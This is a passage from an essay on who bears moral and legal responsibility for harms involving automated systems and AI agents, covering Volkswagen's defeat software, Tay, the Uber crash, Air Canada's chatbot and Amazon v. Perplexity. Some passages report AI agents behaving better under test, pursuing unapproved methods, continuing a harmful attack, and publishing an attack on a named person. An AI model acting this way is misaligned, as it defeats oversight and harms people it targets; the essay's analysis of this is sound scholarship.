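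Such a study is sound when every model faces the same conditions, those conditions cover the range of operators who will use the models, and the researchers report the conditions along with the rate. It is especially useful if the models rank in the same order across settings. In the invented table, A is safer than B under both operators, so a buyer can prefer A without knowing which kind of operator will run it. The size of the advantage still depends on the operator. A laboratory that tested both models only under the careful operator would find rates of 1% and 2%, and might reasonably treat the models as interchangeable.

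Studying the model alone misleads when readers take a rate measured in one setting as a fixed trait. AISI deliberately tested under permissive conditions, which are useful for finding out what a model might do but give a poor estimate of how often customers' agents will do it. Customers also receive something different from what AISI tested, and for them the relevant unit includes the safeguards Anthropic runs on its public model Fable 5. Anthropic says these safeguards would have flagged the behaviour immediately had they been on. That may well be true, but the replays did not test it.

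Even when two agents behave differently because their models differ, the difference between the models still needs an explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's training rewarded reasoning that led to a completed task, whether or not the reasoning was valid. They could not check this because they lacked information about the training process. Anthropic, the developer, has that information.

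## Volkswagen's emissions software: moral responsibility shared by people and code

Volkswagen's diesel cars were a much simpler forerunner of the AI models that may have behaved better because they detected signs of a test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had sold cars whose software could recognise an official emissions test. One sign was that the steering wheel hardly moved, as happens when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. The software ran the pollution controls properly during a test but turned them down on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

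Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software's instructions on purpose, whereas researchers often have to guess where a language model's behaviour came from. This makes Volkswagen a clear case for asking how people and code can do wrong together, and which of them deserve the blame.

### Managers, engineers and software

In *AI, agency and responsibility*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) use the Volkswagen case to distinguish causal agency from intentional agency. An alarm clock has causal agency because it affects when people get up, while a person who wakes somebody also has intentional agency because they mean to do it. Johnson and Verdicchio add triadic agency, in which a user, a designer and an artefact produce a result together. Their "user" is whoever commissions the artefact, in this case Volkswagen's top management. The managers wanted cars that performed well and passed the emissions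 test, the engineers designed a way to do both, and the software carried it out in every car.

On this account, the engineers, the managers and the software are all part of the agency behind the fraud, but only the people can be responsible for it. Management claimed that the engineers had acted alone because they knew the engines could not meet the standard without expensive changes and were afraid to say so. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that the managers had still set the goals and created a culture in which engineers feared admitting failure. Both groups may therefore be to blame, the engineers for the deceit and the managers for making it likely.

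Johnson and Verdicchio give two arguments against holding the software responsible. The first is that computation and human intentions are different in kind, so a program has intentions only metaphorically. They concede that they cannot disprove the opposite view. The second is that holding someone responsible is a way of getting people to behave well, so responsibility belongs with whoever can prevent the harm. Punishing an engineer may affect what the next engineer agrees to write, which blaming the emissions software cannot do. This second argument is stronger because it does not rest on a disputed theory of mind.

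Johnson and Verdicchio also imagine Volkswagen replacing its engineers with an advanced AI, which management tells to get the car through the test without making it more expensive. The AI invents the same trick. Responsibility would depend on whether management had ruled out illegal solutions, and whether the AI's builders had asked if it would be used where laws applied. This was a thought experiment in 2018, but the UK AI Security Institute's test of July 2026 came close to it, because the agent chose a method that nobody had approved. Applied to that test, their questions would be about the institute's test design and Anthropic's training.

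### Volkswagen's drivers and Tay's users

About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software, and they emitted nearly all the excess pollution while someone was driving them. The drivers were causes of the pollution in the ordinary sense, because it would not have happened if they had not driven. Johnson and Verdicchio do not discuss them, but their distinction explains why the drivers were not culpable. A driver intentionally drove to work but did not intentionally exceed an emissions limit, because she did not know she was exceeding one.

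Ignorance excuses people only if they could not reasonably have known better. Volkswagen's drivers had bought cars that had passed the official test. The gap between test and road emissions came to light after researchers at West Virginia University drove some of the cars with portable measuring equipment, which no ordinary owner could be expected to do. The excuse is limited, though, because drivers knew that diesel engines pollute to some degree, and those who kept driving after September 2015 also knew about the software, although many had to wait for a repair.

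Users can also knowingly cause an automated agent's harmful output. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was meant to learn from its conversations on Twitter. Some users set out to corrupt it, and within hours it was posting racist abuse. Many of the worst messages were sentences that users had told Tay to repeat. Microsoft took it offline within a day.

In *Talking to Bots* (2016), Gina Neff and Peter Nagy studied people's reactions to Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Some saw Tay as a victim of its users, and others saw it as a threat. Neff and Nagy used the case to argue for what they called symbiotic agency, in which people and a technology act through each other. The moral question also depends on intent. The people who baited Tay contributed to its output much as Volkswagen drivers contributed to the pollution, but unlike the drivers, they intended the result.

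Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack, and also accepted "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". These statements are compatible, because the attackers were to blame for what they made Tay post, and Microsoft was to blame for releasing a program that strangers could so easily manipulate. Studying only Tay and its developers would have revealed the weakness but left out the people who exploited it. Microsoft already had a similar chatbot in China, Xiaoice, with tens of millions of users and no comparable scandal. This suggests that the users made much of the difference, though the two services also worked under different rules.

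### Many hands, and machines that learn

Volkswagen's engineers knew they were cheating. Blame is harder to place when many people each contribute a little and none intends harm. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this as the problem of "many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. The software had errors, the manufacturer had removed hardware safeguards used in earlier models, the error messages were obscure, and the company was slow to believe reports of overdoses. People usually blame someone whose fault caused the harm. When the faults are spread across a team, each person's share can look too small to count, so nobody is held responsible for the deaths.

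Nissenbaum thought people could prevent this. She also criticised the habits of treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and selling software while refusing liability for it. All three habits persist with AI agents. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites her when it warns that responsibility for such agents may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite".

Agents also add more contributors to an action. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), one action may reflect a system prompt, a user's prompt, the model's own output and the effects of tools or other agents. Human organisations have a chain of command that settles who is ultimately responsible. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that systems of many agents lack this. The agent that assigns tasks has formal authority but sees little of how the others reason, and the agent that does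 the work lacks the wider context.

In cases like the Therac-25, a patient investigator can find people who made mistakes. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines could cause harm even though nobody had made one. His argument runs as follows:

1. A manufacturer or operator is responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
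2. A machine that learns may come to behave in ways that its manufacturer and operator could not, even in principle, have predicted.
3. They are therefore not responsible for that behaviour.
4. Society must give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility.

The first step is the weak one. Sven Nyholm (2017) points out in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that someone who uses a dangerous device that works at random is responsible for the damage because they chose to use it, even though nobody could have predicted the damage. By the same reasoning, MJ Rathbun's operator is not excused just because nobody could have predicted the attack on Scott Shambaugh.

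Christian List (2021) defends a narrower version of the argument in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. He agrees that unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone, but he thinks responsibility gaps can still occur when the developers, operators and regulators were all diligent and the system nevertheless did something for which a human would have been blamed. Such a case differs from an ordinary accident only if the machine was an agent in its own right. Otherwise, the harm is like storm damage, which is regrettable but no one's fault.

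None of the earlier cases is a clear gap of this kind, because in each one someone could have taken more care. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes a culpability gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed, from other gaps in responsibility, where nobody can explain a decision, where public bodies give citizens no explanation, or where nobody is aware or motivated enough to prevent harm. In the MJ Rathbun case, the operator was culpable, but nobody could explain why the agent had treated a routine refusal as prejudice.

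### The senior partner and the crumple zone

Nyholm argues that today's automated systems do not act alone. He grants that a self-driving car is a fairly advanced agent, because it pursues goals, follows traffic rules and responds to its surroundings. But people choose the destination, write the rules and can stop the car. He compares this to an adult who takes a child along to rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult plans the robbery and supervises. Both are agents, but the adult is the one to blame.

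Addbot fits this description well. MJ Rathbun fits it less well, because its operator hardly supervised it. But operators should not escape responsibility by failing to supervise, and Nyholm's approach does not let them. He proposes asking who is *able* to start, take over or stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it and who understands how it works. MJ Rathbun's operator could have stopped it at any time. Nyholm accepts that there could be real gaps in responsibility if people lost control of a machine altogether.

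The idea of a partnership may add little here. Partners usually share a goal and know that they share it, which a child can do and a car probably cannot. The passenger would be just as responsible for the car as for any other dangerous equipment. Nyholm's contribution is the list of questions, which is most useful when several people have some control.

Nyholm illustrates this with two crashes from 2016. When a Google test car hit a bus, Google accepted some of the responsibility. When a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck and the man inside the car was killed, Tesla replied that the customer is always in control and responsible. He thinks Tesla's position makes sense if the person in the car is supervising it and would take over when necessary.

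On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision. Its software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also added a one-second delay before hard braking to avoid false alarms. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The safety operator behind the wheel was looking at her phone.

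The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lack of oversight. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 the operator was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

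The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, as *Crisis Governance at the Joints* summarises her idea, the person nearest the system absorbs the blame for failures of a much wider arrangement. The Tempe operator is an imperfect example, because she neglected her duty to watch the road and deserved some of the blame. But Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs them. The criminal process stopped with her, although the crash also depended on decisions she had no power to change.

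Any unit built around one named human risks blaming someone who has little control over the software. The developer in Geiger and Halfaker's account can usually repair the code, and so has some power over what they are blamed for. But if a company assigned one employee to "supervise" a hundred agents, it could name that employee publicly when something went wrong, even though the agents had hardly any supervision.

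### When a company can be responsible

The prosecutor's decision about Uber raises the possibility of blaming an organisation as well as its staff. List and Philip Pettit defended this in *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as anything that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both. The standard is low enough for a simple robot, their opening example, to meet it, and *Beyond Personhood* (2024) observes that many AI systems seem to meet it immediately.

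According to List, an agent must also meet three conditions to be fit to be held responsible. It must have moral agency, which means it can judge options as right or wrong and respond to those judgements. It must know the relevant facts or have reasonable access to them, and it must have control over the choice. Volkswagen's drivers do not meet the knowledge condition, and the software lacks moral agency.

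List holds that a company can meet all three conditions through its procedures, such as review by a compliance department or an ethics committee. The company can even reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. Suppose three managers must decide whether to launch a car, and company policy is to launch it if it is both safe and legal.

| Invented example | Is it safe? | Is it legal? | Should we launch? |
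|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote on safety and legality separately and then apply the policy, the company launches the car, although two of the three think it should not. Managers B and C can each say that they judged honestly and opposed the launch. The company has no such excuse, since it could have used a better procedure. Pettit has this kind of case in mind in *Responsibility Incorporated*, where he argues that blaming a company is not redundant even when some of its members are also to blame. His real-life example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the legal proceedings held no one as responsible as the disaster seemed to warrant.

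Johnson and Verdicchio, by contrast, ascribe responsibility only to humans. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) similarly treats an institution's moral agency as reducible to that of its members. But the argument that responsibility exists to change behaviour seems to favour including companies. Volkswagen itself pleaded guilty in an American court in 2017, and a large fine can change how a company sets goals for its engineers, which imprisoning one of them may not do.

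### Whether a bot and its developer are a responsible agent

List counts a group as an agent only if its behaviour makes no sense without attributing beliefs and goals to the group itself. Workers on strike act jointly, but they are not a group agent in this sense, because an observer can explain the strike by what the individual workers want.

Addbot and Adam Shoreland fail this test because his plan and the bot's rules fully explain its reverts, so attributing a third set of beliefs to the pair would explain nothing more. CyberBot II and its developer fail it more clearly, because the bug made the code work against the developer's aim and the two had no single goal.

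A defender of the joint unit could answer that the pair meets List's conditions for responsibility because the developer can judge, learn the facts and change course. List says something similar about organisations, whose ability to respond to reasons may come entirely from their members and still be real. But the answer works for organisations because their procedures combine several people's judgements, and the result can differ from what each of them thinks. A pair with one human in it has only the developer's judgement, so holding the pair responsible amounts to holding the developer responsible, even if the bot and its developer can be treated as one unit when explaining behaviour.

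An AI agent complicates this because it may supply judgements of its own. List sees no reason in principle why a machine could not be a responsible agent, though he thinks pursuing goals falls well short of moral agency. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he answers Nyholm's point that machines act only when people prompt them by arguing that a system that is dormant between tasks, like a hibernating animal, can still make real choices while it is active. An OpenClaw agent on a timer fits this description fairly well. However, List considers the capacity to choose necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility.

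Claude Mythos 5 shows how hard his conditions are to apply. It continued an attack that it could recognise as harmful when researchers asked, which would normally count as guilt in a human. But its reasoning during the attack had treated the victims as fictional. It may be a moral agent that deceived itself, or a system that can produce moral judgements on request without using them to decide what to do, and attack rates cannot distinguish between these explanations.

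List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they are fit to be held responsible or if legal representatives take responsibility for them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring machines to be moral is too onerous when there are other ways to check a system's quality. The remaining option is to hold the human representatives responsible, and the law already has rules for their position.

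### Whether sharing agency dilutes responsibility

Critics of the assemblage view fear that if everyone and everything contributed to a harm, nobody in particular will have to answer for it. Monica Casper raised an early form of this objection when she warned that the idea of nonhuman agency can draw attention away from people with power.

The conclusion does not follow, because blame is not a fixed quantity that people divide among themselves. A bank robber who recruits a second robber does not become half as guilty. Compensation does have to be divided, because the victim is owed a definite sum, and this may be why people imagine blame works the same way.

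Some definitions of responsibility can leave nobody responsible for what a group does. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines a responsibility gap as a case where nobody involved is counterfactually responsible, which roughly means that none of them could have prevented the outcome. Suppose a dangerous product needs approval from two of three engineers, and all three approve it. No engineer could have stopped it alone, so by this definition none is responsible. Most people would say that all three are, because each knowingly approved a dangerous product. This is a good reason not to make responsibility depend only on what one person could have changed.

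*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a theorem by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that shows a trade-off in a certain class of group decisions. Responsibility is fragmented when different people answer for different aspects of the outcome. A procedure can rule out both fragmentation and gaps in responsibility only if one person dictates the result. Wikipedia's bot policy comes fairly close to that arrangement by making a single operator answer for a program they control. The theorem concerns voting and does not apply directly to software, but it suggests why the arrangement is hard to copy where a model company, a framework's developers and a customer each have some control. In such cases, fragmented responsibility may be the best available, and it is much better than none.

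The objection is stronger as a prediction about how people will behave. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, acknowledge this danger even though they defend a strong form of the assemblage view. Their example, which condenses observations from two research projects, is Noah, a boy who washes his hands compulsively. A wristband measures his heart rate and skin conductance and gently signals him when his stress rises, so that he can use what he has learned in therapy. The therapists cannot fully check the sensor data, the engineers do not treat the boy, and his parents understand neither the algorithm nor its limits. Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility "cannot be attributed to discrete actors" and arises only within the network. They also warn that each participant may then assume that someone else is taking care of it.

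Kropp and Renner criticise Johnson and Verdicchio for overlooking how automatically people often behave. Noah's washing began as a sensible precaution and became something he could not control, while the wristband may come to adjust its own thresholds. The criticism is fair in the case of Noah, whom nobody would blame, but much less persuasive for Volkswagen's engineers, who were under pressure but did not act from compulsion. Kropp and Renner also draw back from their strongest claim. They write that people can deliberately change technology while technology cannot change itself, and that certain actors, none of them the AI, authorise its use. Those actors are distinct, and we can ask them why they authorised it.

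The paper ends with seven guidelines. One is to continuously validate the data processing, the models and the calibration. Another is to ensure that patients and therapists can still manage without the device. These are sensible, but a network cannot carry them out. If the wristband misreads Noah's stress during a football match, it matters whether the manufacturer, the clinic or the therapist was supposed to check it under those conditions. This can be decided in advance even when causes are shared, and a good description of the network helps because it shows who is in a position to notice which fault.

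Alan Chan and colleagues' *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) makes a related reply to the dilution objection. Employers can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, but employees are still considered agents. The paper adds that blaming individuals is not enough, because economic incentives and company culture shape what developers do, as they apparently did at Volkswagen.

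A 2026 framework is meant to connect how a system is described with how duties are assigned. *Behind the Paper*, an author's summary of the article *From Assistants to Agents*, lists its four dimensions as initiative, decision scope, oversight and the attribution of responsibility. For MJ Rathbun, a timer supplied the initiative, the scope extended to publishing about named strangers, there was almost no oversight, and the person responsible was anonymous. Considering these dimensions together shows what went wrong more clearly than asking how autonomous the agent was, because the agent had wide scope in the area where it lacked oversight. The framework does not specify who should be responsible when several parties could be. An institution has to decide that, preferably before the agent starts work, and should choose someone who can stop the agent.

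## Air Canada's chatbot: whom the law holds responsible

If nobody has decided in advance who is responsible for an automated system, a court may have to decide after harm occurs. A small Canadian case about a chatbot shows that the court may need to know very little about the software to do so.

### A refund for a bereavement flight

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought tickets in both directions for about 1,640 Canadian dollars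 and soon applied for a partial refund. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a settlement.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. To succeed, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care, that it had carelessly given misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on this information and lost money as a result.

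According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The phrase about a separate entity is his reading of the airline's case. The airline's own argument was broader and even less plausible, because it would also have freed the company from liability for its human staff.

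Rivers replied that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or a fixed page. He added that customers had no reason to know that one part was accurate and another was not. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 for the difference in fares. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

The tribunal member decided this without learning how the chatbot worked. The airline supplied no information about it, and the decision does not discuss whether its answers were scripted or generated, or whether another firm had built it. An engineer trying to prevent another wrong answer would need to know these things, but Moffatt's claim did not depend on them.

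The decision leaves some doubt about how strict the rule is. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, which suggests that a company could defend itself by showing that it had tested its chatbot thoroughly. But his statement that the airline was responsible for all the information on its site makes that defence harder. Other courts do not have to follow the tribunal. Sookman (2024), in the legal commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regards the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on people's liability for their pre-programmed tools.

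### Contracts that no human reads

The same choice arose in contract law decades earlier, when companies began to let computers place and accept orders. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, calls a program that does this an "electronic agent". Two such agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects these contracts, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

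The official comment on the 1999 act describes an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. Despite its name, it is not an agent in the legal sense. But the drafters foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously as well as automatically, and they left courts free to adapt the definition.

The federal act requires a person behind the program but does not explain how to identify that person. The Model Law on Automated Contracting does. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) wrote it as a text that countries can copy into their own law, and the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on it, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), without a vote in December 2024. Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on who an automated action is attributed to. If they have not agreed, the action "is attributed to the person who uses the system for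 that purpose". Nobody can deny that an action is theirs "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected".

The guide UNCITRAL published with the text lists facts that may help identify the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The user doesn't have to know about each step. If TomWikiAssist had ordered goods instead of writing articles, Bryan Jacobs would fit this description, even though he would not have picked them. The drafters avoided the word "autonomous" because it might imply that a system has a will of its own.

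Attribution in this sense is narrower than responsibility. The rule attributes an output to a person rather than to the machine, and other law determines what that person owes.

An optional article also gives some protection against unexpected results. Suppose a hotel's AI booking agent offers a room for $2 when rooms normally cost $200. The offer counts as the hotel's, but the customer cannot rely on it if the hotel could not reasonably have expected it and the customer knew, or should have known, that. Such a rule would hardly have helped Air Canada, because a grieving customer would have had no reason to think a 90-day refund period was a mistake.

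### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has rejected the separate-entity argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316 bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". It took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. The bill's author, Maggy Krell, pointed to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

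The statute removes one defence but does not make anyone automatically liable. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee begins with the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Plaintiffs suing for negligence must still prove that lack of care, and defendants may still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or present evidence that somebody else was at fault.

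The argument about foresight may restore part of the defence that AB 316 bans. If Scott Shambaugh sued MJ Rathbun's operator in California, the operator could not argue in defence that the agent had written the attack by itself. But the operator could make the similar argument that no reasonable person would expect a program for fixing scientific software to attack a named volunteer. The court would then have to examine the operator's conduct and ask what a careful person would have expected after telling an agent "Don't stand down", giving it a blog and declining to read its posts. The operator would probably do badly on that question. Shambaugh would first have to find out whom to sue, though, and AB 316 does not address anonymous operators.

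### Separate duties for developers and operators

AB 316 covers developers and users in a single phrase and leaves courts to determine who did what. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives them different duties. A provider, roughly the developer, develops an AI system or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer, roughly the operator, uses a system under its own authority. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit.

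| Matter | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identifies and reduces risks throughout the system's life | Follows the provider's instructions and monitors the system in use |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns trained and competent people to oversee it |
| Records | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
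| Danger | Corrects, disables, withdraws or recalls the system | Stops using it and informs the provider and the authorities |

Under the act, most of these duties were originally to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The table therefore shows how lawmakers divided the duties in 2024, but companies may not have to meet them yet.

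A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. For example, a business that set up a general office agent to screen job applicants could become the agent's provider without writing any code.

However, the definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. MJ Rathbun's operator, who described the project as a social experiment, might therefore have had no duties as a deployer. The act also relies mainly on regulators and fines, so people harmed by an AI system must seek compensation under other laws.

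The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

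Manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise from updates under their control. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also become liable as a manufacturer, as can the maker of a defective component. A company that supplies the model for another firm's agent might therefore be liable alongside that firm. But someone who runs a product is not ordinarily its manufacturer, so claims against a careless operator depend on national negligence law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier in cases involving AI, but decided in 2025 to withdraw it.

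The directive also compensates only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so Moffatt could not have used it. Shambaugh could not have recovered for damage to his reputation alone. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it does not apply to many of the volunteers who write the code that agents depend on.

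### Amazon, Perplexity and the shopper

Most of these rules assume that a court can distinguish using a system from supplying it. That is hard with a shopping agent, because the customer names the goal while a company's model chooses the clicks. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity raised the question of whether the customer or Perplexity was acting.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that Comet runs on the customer's computer and loads Amazon's pages as any browser would. When the assistant shops, it takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step on the page. On this description, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

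Amazon told Perplexity to stop, tried to block its assistant and then sued. It relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken this law and ordered it to keep its agents out, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company had kept entering Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop.

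The Ninth Circuit appeals court put her order on hold and heard the case in June. One judge, Eric Tung, suggested that the customer might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. Another, John Hinderaker, asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Both remarks come from a wire report carried by Stockopedia.

On 4 August the court cancelled the order. It held that the customer was the one who accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. The judges wrote, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also held that sending instructions from a server did not count as entering Amazon's system. The court added that the same law carries criminal penalties, so a ruling for Amazon might have exposed shoppers to prosecution for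 helping Perplexity gain access.

UNCITRAL's test explains both this result and the one in *Moffatt*, where the company answered for its chatbot, although the two may look like opposites. Air Canada used its chatbot to inform customers, and the shopper used Comet's assistant to shop. Under the test, each act is attributed to whoever was using the software for that purpose.

The ruling depends heavily on where the software runs. WSGR Data Advisor concludes that companies offering agents should avoid direct connections between their servers and the sites their agents visit. If Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers, it might be the one accessing Amazon, even if the shopper typed the same request and the model chose the same clicks. Geiger's claim about moving his bot to a shared server is easier to accept here, because in this area of law where a program runs can change who is treated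 as acting.

That is an odd general basis for deciding responsibility, and the court did not offer it as one. It limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" and said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, thinks courts will now examine how agent makers help their users, and treat a maker as the responsible party if it crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line". He recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company that supplied software ticket brokers with a way to buy up seats. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG kept helping them avoid being blocked.

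Goldman also asks what the ruling means for shoppers. If the access counts as theirs, Amazon might have claims against them. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through the terms its customers accept. The law can therefore treat clicks chosen by a company's model as the shopper's own, and the shopper can be in breach of terms that few customers will have read.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing in a statement reported by MLex (2026) that website owners were best placed to guard against the "rogue actions and unintended consequences" of agents. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), the complaint accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court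 that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The judges had tied their ruling to the facts before them, so a serious error about how Comet works could matter a good deal.

Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, the evening before. It told Muse's users in a message that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use these details without seeing them. Constantin notes that both of Amazon's moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. The message follows from the August ruling because it treats the agent's visit as the customer's own act, even though Amazon's dispute is with Meta.

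### Defendants and shares

In all these examples, the law holds a person or company responsible rather than the software. This agrees with Geiger and Halfaker's advice but doesn't support the idea that person and program act as one, since judges and drafters keep calling the program a tool. The responsible party is also not always the developer. Air Canada was held responsible as the operator, the Ninth Circuit pointed to the user, and the European directive starts with the manufacturer.

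A court also has to decide who the defendants are and how much each must pay. Identifying the assemblage behind an action doesn't settle either question. For example, the company that supplied electricity to Wikipedia's servers helped make Addbot's edits possible, but nobody would sue it over them.

The nearest legal equivalent to shared agency is joint and several liability. A victim can collect the whole sum from any one of the liable parties, which can then seek contributions from the others. Suppose an agent causes $100,000 of damage, and a court assigns 70% of the fault to its operator, 20% to the model company and 10% to a commercial framework developer. If the operator has vanished, the victim can still collect $100,000 from the model company. If each party owed only its own share, the victim would get $30,000 from the two remaining parties.

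The European directive makes companies jointly and severally liable when they are liable for the same damage. In California personal injury cases, defendants can be jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each owes only its own share of the damages for pain and distress. AB 316 lets defendants argue that others were at fault, so a victim whose main injury was distress could lose most of the award if most of the fault lay with an operator nobody could find.

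Joint liability is especially useful when causes interact, as with the invented model B that caused serious harm only under a careless operator. The victim can collect before the model company and the operator have settled what each owes the other. To divide the loss between them, the court can compare how far each fell short of reasonable care, without working out how many percentage points of risk each one caused. But joint liability applies only to parties whom some rule already makes liable, so contributing to the harm isn't enough by itself. It can also seem harsh to make a rich company pay for a fault that was mostly somebody else's. The usual defence is that someone must bear the loss, and the victim did nothing wrong.

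### Making the agent a defendant

Another possibility is to give the agent legal personhood, so that it could own property, make contracts and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they caused. The Commission did not propose such a status. In 2024 Utah barred its courts and public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

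The case for making agents legal persons does not require them to be conscious. Companies are legal persons, and maritime law lets a claimant sue a ship itself and have it seized when its owner is out of reach. An agent that had to register and hold money or insurance could likewise give victims something to claim against when its operator was anonymous or when no human was at fault (a responsibility gap). *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* adds that lawmakers can assign the rights and duties of persons separately. They could make an agent subject to sanctions without giving it a right to vote or to go on existing.

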